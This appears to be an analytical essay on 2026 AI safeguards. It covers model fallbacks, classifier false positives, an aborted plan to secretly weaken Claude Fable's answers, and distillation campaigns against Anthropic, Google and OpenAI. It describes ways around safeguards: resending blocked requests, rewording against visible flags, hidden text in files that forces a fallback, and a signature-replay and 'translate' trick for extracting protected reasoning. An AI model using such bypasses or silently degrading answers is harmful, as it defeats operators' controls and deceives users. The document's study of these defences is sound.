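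These account-level checks ended once a temporary period had run out and recent activity no longer looked risky. New risky requests extended the period. The rule combined a minimum dwell time with a separate test for returning, much as control engineers recommend, although a patient attacker could meet both conditions by waiting. Users who did not want to wait for a check could resend the request to Luna, the weakest of the three models, but OpenAI left that decision to them. The later *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* mentions neither Luna nor account-level checks. It describes only a delay, after which the answer is either shown or withheld.

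### GPT-6 and the return of access

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can change its behaviour without a switch to another model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This should disrupt a wrongly flagged user less than a switch would, because Astra remains available for unrelated work. Neither the overview nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how users get off the high-risk list or whether they learn that they are on it. If they don't, the stricter setting is a hidden response, because a refusal looks the same whatever caused it.

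Astra also has a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitor's mistakes could interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops.

Identity checks have become stricter as the models have improved. Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require Red. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page for Daybreak, individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. Someone who loses access because of their security settings must fix them, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee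 of approval. Approved users may still see a message that OpenAI has sent a request to a fallback model.

Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some users because of a technical fault in its process, apologised, and asked them to apply again. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), from the same website as the earlier developers' guide, reports that the verification process has at times blocked accounts that needed it to clear a false positive. It recommends applying before access becomes urgent, because approval typically takes several business days. A security team that waits to apply until it is under attack may therefore have to work with a weaker model for most of the emergency.

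### How Claude Fable falls back and returns

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but the public version, Fable, has much stronger safeguards. At launch, Fable sent flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The rules for switching models have since changed, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current ones for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

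| Subject of the flagged request | Fallback model | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Developing advanced language models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

The Claude apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation so that they can edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that safeguards on developing language models were hidden until complaints led Anthropic to reveal them.

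Users can restore Fable themselves, so an attacker can return to it at once. The classifiers check every request, so the defence depends on catching the next dangerous one, not on keeping the attacker away. Phan and colleagues' control system worked the same way, though with a safety guarantee that Anthropic's classifiers lack. An early return does no additional harm if the classifiers catch the next attempt, but it lets the attacker try again immediately.

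Honest users may find it harder to stay on Fable than to return to it. The classifiers read the whole conversation, so the text that caused the first fallback can cause another while it remains. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. Starting a new conversation should also remove the flagged text, unless the model reads it again from a file or stored memory.

In the API, by contrast, developers have to request automatic fallback, and without it a flagged request produces only a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that include the fallback setting go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that Fable would probably decline. The routing is not guaranteed, so developers have to allow for an earlier return to Fable. The service stores a coded fingerprint of the conversation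 instead of the messages.

This narrow scope protects other work. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) report in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that when several AI agents work on one job, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus, while the rest stay on Fable. The narrow scope also lets an attacker compare the two models, because the normal model remains available in the next conversation. However, the comparison would reveal little about the switch, since the API already names the model that answered and the kind of classifier that intervened.

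Anthropic has also had to withdraw and restore the whole service once. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier before service resumed on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Attackers who returned in July therefore faced a changed defence, which also flagged more of honest programmers' routine coding and debugging.

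### How often users lose the better model

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's figure at launch, which was that fallbacks occurred in under 5 per cent of sessions. That average covers all users, including those who never mentioned biology or security. If one user in 20 worked in those fields and the model fell back in all of their sessions, but never in anyone else's, the average would be 5 per cent.

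Fallbacks were concentrated in certain subjects by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this the safety margin. For biology, the margin at launch covered almost the entire subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Requests involving professional research in areas such as virology and drug design still trigger the fallback.

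The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites one affected user, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Fable could fall back on the first turn of a conversation. Complaints about Codex came mostly from software developers. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* lists reports from one user reorganising the interface of their own program, another entering a machine-learning competition, and a third whose program read browser cookies. These reports show which kinds of harmless work can trigger a switch, but not how often switches happen. Security professionals probably see more switches than most users, and Anthropic tells them to expect high fallback rates.

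Independent measurements are rare. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) made some incidentally in *Permission Denied*, while studying how coding agents cope with security restrictions on the computers they use. They gave 12 models the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of programming and system administration. Each model tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 801 trials per model.

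Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in 27.6 per cent of Fable 5's independent Terminal-Bench trials, compared with the 20.9 per cent that Anthropic had reported. The figures are not directly comparable, because two-thirds of the independent trials ran under restrictions. Timing may explain the gap better, since Anthropic published its figure at launch and the independent trials appear to have run after mid-July, when the stricter cybersecurity classifier was already in use. Both rates are far above 5 per cent because Terminal-Bench contains security tasks that most customers never attempt.

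Fable answered every request in 72.4 per cent of trials, Opus answered every request in 12.9 per cent, and the remaining 14.7 per cent used both. Opus answered 29.9 per cent of all requests but was used in only 27.6 per cent of trials, so those trials must have been longer than average. Their tasks may have been harder, or Opus may have needed more steps. A published score for Fable 5 on this test therefore reflects the performance of both models.

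Outright refusals had less effect. With no restrictions on the computer, they caused failures in 18 of 1,335 trials across the five affected models, or 1.3 per cent, and lowered no model's score by more than 2.2 percentage points. But this count leaves out tasks that failed because Opus was less capable than Fable. A comparison by Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, includes those failures. On a later version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9. The stronger safeguards reduced the number of tasks completed by about a twelfth.

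Davidovich and colleagues also recorded that OpenAI's checks flagged GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 trials. Each time, the Codex software automatically reconnected and tried again. In 25 of these trials it got through and finished the run, and 23 of those runs succeeded. The checks flagged some attempts at a task but not other, identical ones. This inconsistency spares honest users some interruptions, but an attacker would also benefit from resending a blocked request, as with the randomised image classifiers that Lucas and colleagues tested.

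### Credits and charges

Switching models can make a conversation more expensive as well as lower its quality. Language model services store the processed form of a long conversation in a cache so they do not have to reprocess it at every turn. Each model needs its own cache, so the new model cannot use the old model's. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing a new cache normally costs 1.25 or 2 times the basic price of the text, depending on how long the cache lasts, while reading an existing one costs a tenth of the basic price.

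Anthropic gives a credit for the difference. With the credit, switching a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens at the lower rate, compared with 125,000 without it. The API applies the credit automatically when it handles the fallback. Developers who write their own fallback have to claim the credit within five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

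At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it blocked before producing any output. It now charges for them in three of the four categories, and says the purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Cybersecurity is exempt because Anthropic charges only where it has measured few false positives.

The charge for a blocked prompt is too small to stop a determined attacker. Forrester gives a launch price of $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5, so a blocked prompt of 1,000 tokens costs one cent and 10,000 such prompts cost $100. The charge may matter more to someone copying the model, who needs many answers. Honest users often pay more for each request blocked by mistake, because their conversations tend to be longer than an attacker's test prompts. A biologist who had pasted in 100,000 tokens of research papers would pay $1 for the blocked request if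 none of the text was cached, and would then pay for the answer from Opus.

### Text that the user did not write

Anthropic's classifiers check everything that Fable reads, including web pages, files, stored memories and material from connected services. They need to, because an attacker could otherwise hide a dangerous request in a document. As a result, someone who controls a web page or shared file could move another person's conversation to the weaker model without access to their account.

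At the least, this would waste the victim's time and money. It could also be the first step of a larger attack if the weaker model is easier to mislead with instructions hidden in what it reads, as older models often are. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to such instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Neither model is a fallback for the other. The risks of waste and of a larger attack are inferred from the published rules, not from reported incidents. A visible notice helps a person see that something unexpected has happened, but an automated agent running overnight will miss it unless its developer has written code to check which model answered.

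The weaker model also needs safeguards because it receives the requests that looked most dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a chain of fallbacks. Opus 5.5 passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5, which has its own classifiers and passes higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, and if it refuses, the user has to edit the request. In the trials by Davidovich and colleagues, every Claude model refused one protein-design task, so switching among them could not help.

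Without such safeguards, a fallback withholds only what the weaker model cannot do, which can be very little. When Anthropic repeated the work described in the Amazon report, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tested could write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic presented this as evidence that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Fable. But it also means that sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would have protected nobody unless Opus itself refused them.

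### How many attacks did the switches stop?

This cannot be determined from either company's published figures. A fallback rate measures how often the classifier raises a flag, which may be triggered by an attacker, a student or a misread file. A low rate could mean that attacks are rare, that the classifier misses them, or both. The 85 per cent fall in biology fallbacks shows that users were interrupted less often, and the 99 per cent success rate against the Amazon technique applies to one method that Anthropic had already studied.

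An attacker whose request is correctly flagged may still succeed by rewording it, opening another account, using a different company's model or getting what they need from the fallback model. Outside researchers can measure how much the safeguards hinder harmless tasks by running such tasks themselves, as Davidovich and colleagues did, but they can't see who else triggers the safeguards or what those people do next. OpenAI and Anthropic could estimate how often the safeguards stop attacks by having experts review random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and by following what the flagged accounts did afterwards.

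## Commercial systems that alter answers without saying so

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its new safeguards included the visible fallback to Opus. As another new safeguard, Anthropic planned to make Fable's own answers worse, without telling the user, when requests were about building advanced language models. It disclosed this on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

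Anthropic rewrote the passage within two days, but the blogger Willison (2026) had copied the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original passage applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM means large language model). Its examples were software for pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text), systems for spreading training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer such requests itself, rather than another model taking over, and the user would see no notice.

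### Three ways to weaken an answer

The passage named three techniques. The simplest is prompt modification, which changes the text the model reads. For example, an operator could add an instruction, which the user would never see, to keep the answer general.

A steering vector changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Engineers can make one by recording the activations for two kinds of answer, such as thorough and superficial ones, and calculating the average difference. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model is writing pushes it towards one kind of answer, and a larger multiple has a stronger effect.

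Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. In one common method, engineers keep a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters fixed and add the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000. The thin grids have 64,000 parameters in total, compared with 16 million in the original, so they take little storage and an operator can load them only for certain requests.

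Weakening one skill can damage others. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase signs of apparent distress. The original passage did not specify how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of requests. This is separate from the visible fallback rate of under 5 per cent, which counts sessions and covers other subjects. The altered answers would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1 per cent of all requests and received nearly all the altered answers, about 30 per cent of their requests would be affected. If they were heavy users and sent 1 per cent of all requests, about 3 per cent of theirs would be affected.

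### The reversal

AI researchers objected at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling it "shockingly hostile".

On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

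Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up. The same article describes the hidden version as defaulting to a less capable model, but the original passage explicitly ruled that out.

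### The argument for hiding it

Anthropic defended concealment mainly as a way to reduce false positives. Users who can see that a classifier has flagged a request can reword it until it is no longer flagged. A visible classifier therefore has to be broad enough to catch the rewordings, so it also flags more harmless requests. A hidden classifier can be narrower because attackers don't know which wordings it misses. In a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said that making a visible safeguard robust takes time, while a hidden one allowed it to release Fable quickly "with very few false positives".

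Automated searches have used visible flags as feedback to find prompts that get past safeguards. Feng and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers used rejections in much the same way.

Degraded answers would also have been hard to recognise, because repeating a request would probably have triggered the safeguard again. Mythos 5 could have served as a reference, but only a small number of trusted partners had access to it.

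The advice could also be slow to test. An engineer can time a program for an AI chip in minutes, but a bad decision about pretraining may not show until the company has spent weeks training a model. Soosahabi and Namsani's argument for misdirection is strongest when checks take this long.

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic was most worried about companies that would ignore that rule.

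### The argument against hiding it

A hidden safeguard keeps users from reporting its mistakes to the operator. A programmer who is told about a mistaken switch to Opus can report it, and enough reports will show where the classifier is too broad. Without a notice, the programmer knows only that the answer was poor. Outsiders also could not check the estimate of 0.03 per cent, or notice if Anthropic later widened the category.

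Anthropic had published the policy but did not tell users when it applied it, so everyone whose work came near the category had a reason to doubt every answer, including the unaltered ones. Suppose a university researcher tries a training method that Fable recommended, and it fails. The method may have been a bad idea, Fable may have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened the advice. The researcher cannot tell which, even if the safeguard never affected the answer.

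In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict its models, but asked why it had not used a visible fallback for AI research as it had for biology. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly said that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell them it won't.

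Such a safeguard may deceive only honest users. A competitor that expects degraded answers can treat any doubtful answer as a refusal and use another model, while a student has no reason to suspect anything. Anthropic's later reports show that some competitors test its safeguards on a large scale, but nobody has shown that those competitors could have recognised these alterations without a normal answer for comparison.

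Lambert also thought the policy had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested that if the aim was to slow AI development, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

The hidden version was in service too briefly to show whether it would have worked. Anthropic apologized for the trade-off but did not concede that concealment would have failed against competitors. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the visible classifier had to be broader, so false positives were likely to rise after the change. In the revised system card, Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly, and promises to improve the classifiers' precision later.

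The loss of trust seems the most serious objection, because a lower false positive rate would not have removed it. Keeping the whole policy secret might have avoided the immediate doubts, but only until someone discovered or leaked it.

### Recognising a distillation campaign

Distillation campaigns have lasted longer and are better evidence of what happens when an operator responds during an attack. Someone copying a model needs many answers from it, so the operator has time to notice and react.

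Google described one such campaign in February 2026. Its Gemini models normally show users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full trace. In more than 100,000 prompts, someone told Gemini to write its thinking in the main language of the user's question. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes from the range of questions that the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

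Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces. The report adds that Google has defences that "can degrade student model performance", which sound similar to the altered traces Savani and colleagues tested. It does not explain how these defences change the answers, whether Google notifies affected users, or how much worse the student models became.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

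That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily send. The individual prompts also looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and many variations of the same prompt.

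Bans had limited effect because the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The release was an ordinary product launch, not a defence, but MiniMax's reaction shows how quickly a well-organised copier can adjust to a change of model.

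### Larger campaigns in the summer

The campaigns grew after February. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic had measured much more activity by September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

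| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

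These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions. The company campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China, and such findings support its case. Lambert complained in June that the evidence published by then was too thin for outsiders to judge.

Alibaba's requests contained a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool and continued the campaign.

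Another company, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked. Clear rejections helped it identify those techniques, which supports the case for concealing rejections. But concealment would have solved only part of the problem, since a copier can also recognise success by reading the traces it obtains.

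### Changing what the answer reveals

In September, Anthropic listed blocked requests, banned accounts, identity checks and several changes to how Claude handles its reasoning. The list did not include deliberately false answers.

Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace, so a stolen transcript contains less of the working. Everyone gets the summary, so the defence doesn't depend on detecting copiers.

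The full reasoning still has to be available to Claude during a long conversation. Anthropic's API therefore returns a "thinking signature", a reference that the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the service can look up the original reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited this in three steps:

1. They saved the signature from one of Claude's answers.
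2. They started a new session and included the signature in it.
3. They persuaded Claude to turn the signature back into the full reasoning.

Another attacker asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Both attackers changed the context around the protected reasoning and then got the model to repeat it.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in early July, in which the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking any encryption.

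OpenAI's API now drops any protected reasoning that follows an edited message, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Classifiers also scan the text a model sends to outside tools, because a copier could ask the model to put its reasoning there instead of in the answer.

These rules affect honest developers too. Someone who corrects an early message in a long conversation may lose the reasoning that followed, and the model may have to redo it. O'Shei also objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent works alone for hours, the first sign that it has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning, so hiding it may delay the discovery of a serious mistake.

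OpenAI found some evidence that summaries protect a model. When it trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries. The difference remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Javaheri and colleagues, however, found that such training could undo most of the damage from altered traces.

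### Customers behind the copier

Giving false answers to suspected copiers could harm people who have never dealt with the operator. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi models. Over one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of certain programming tools.

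If Anthropic had secretly given those accounts wrong answers, Moonshot's customers would have received them. One customer was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, who had no way of knowing that Claude was involved and so no reason to expect Anthropic's defences. A refusal would have been safer, because Moonshot would have had to answer with its own model or return an error.

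Some copiers avoid sending suspicious requests. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The original users had asked ordinary questions for their own purposes, so a defence triggered by suspicious requests would probably not have flagged them. Summarised reasoning still helps, because the transcripts cannot contain the full reasoning, which the users never received.

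### How much less did copiers obtain?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the strongest claim of success. On 12 October, the company reported early evidence that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the fall in extracted reasoning tokens as "10 to 100 times", which is the same range.

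The main uncertainty is that Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. If copiers hid their copying better, the measured amount would fall even though the real amount did not. Copiers who switch to another company's model also lower Anthropic's figure, even if they copy just as much overall.

Even a real reduction of this size could leave a useful amount of material. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The comparison is rough, because an exchange without its reasoning trace is less useful to someone copying the model.

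The defences can mistakenly block honest customers' requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate of under 0.1 per cent for the classifiers, or fewer than 1,000 mistaken blocks per million legitimate requests. Anthropic may charge for these blocked requests.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI measured resistance to attack in an internal test rather than by counting real campaigns. The main result, as O'Shei reports it, was that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

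This test avoids the problem of undetected copying, because OpenAI knew about every attempt. But a low average success rate matters less if the attacker can identify the techniques that work and repeat them. If 0.2 per cent of 12,000 techniques succeeded, the attacker would have 24 to reuse. OpenAI would then have to notice and block those before the attacker collected enough traces, and a test of single attempts does not measure whether it could.

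Zhipu's case is the clearest sign that a safeguard changed a copier's plans. The company wanted to copy cybersecurity skills and first tried Fable, which has strict safeguards in that field. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on Fable and continue its campaign against Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because Zhipu's employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.
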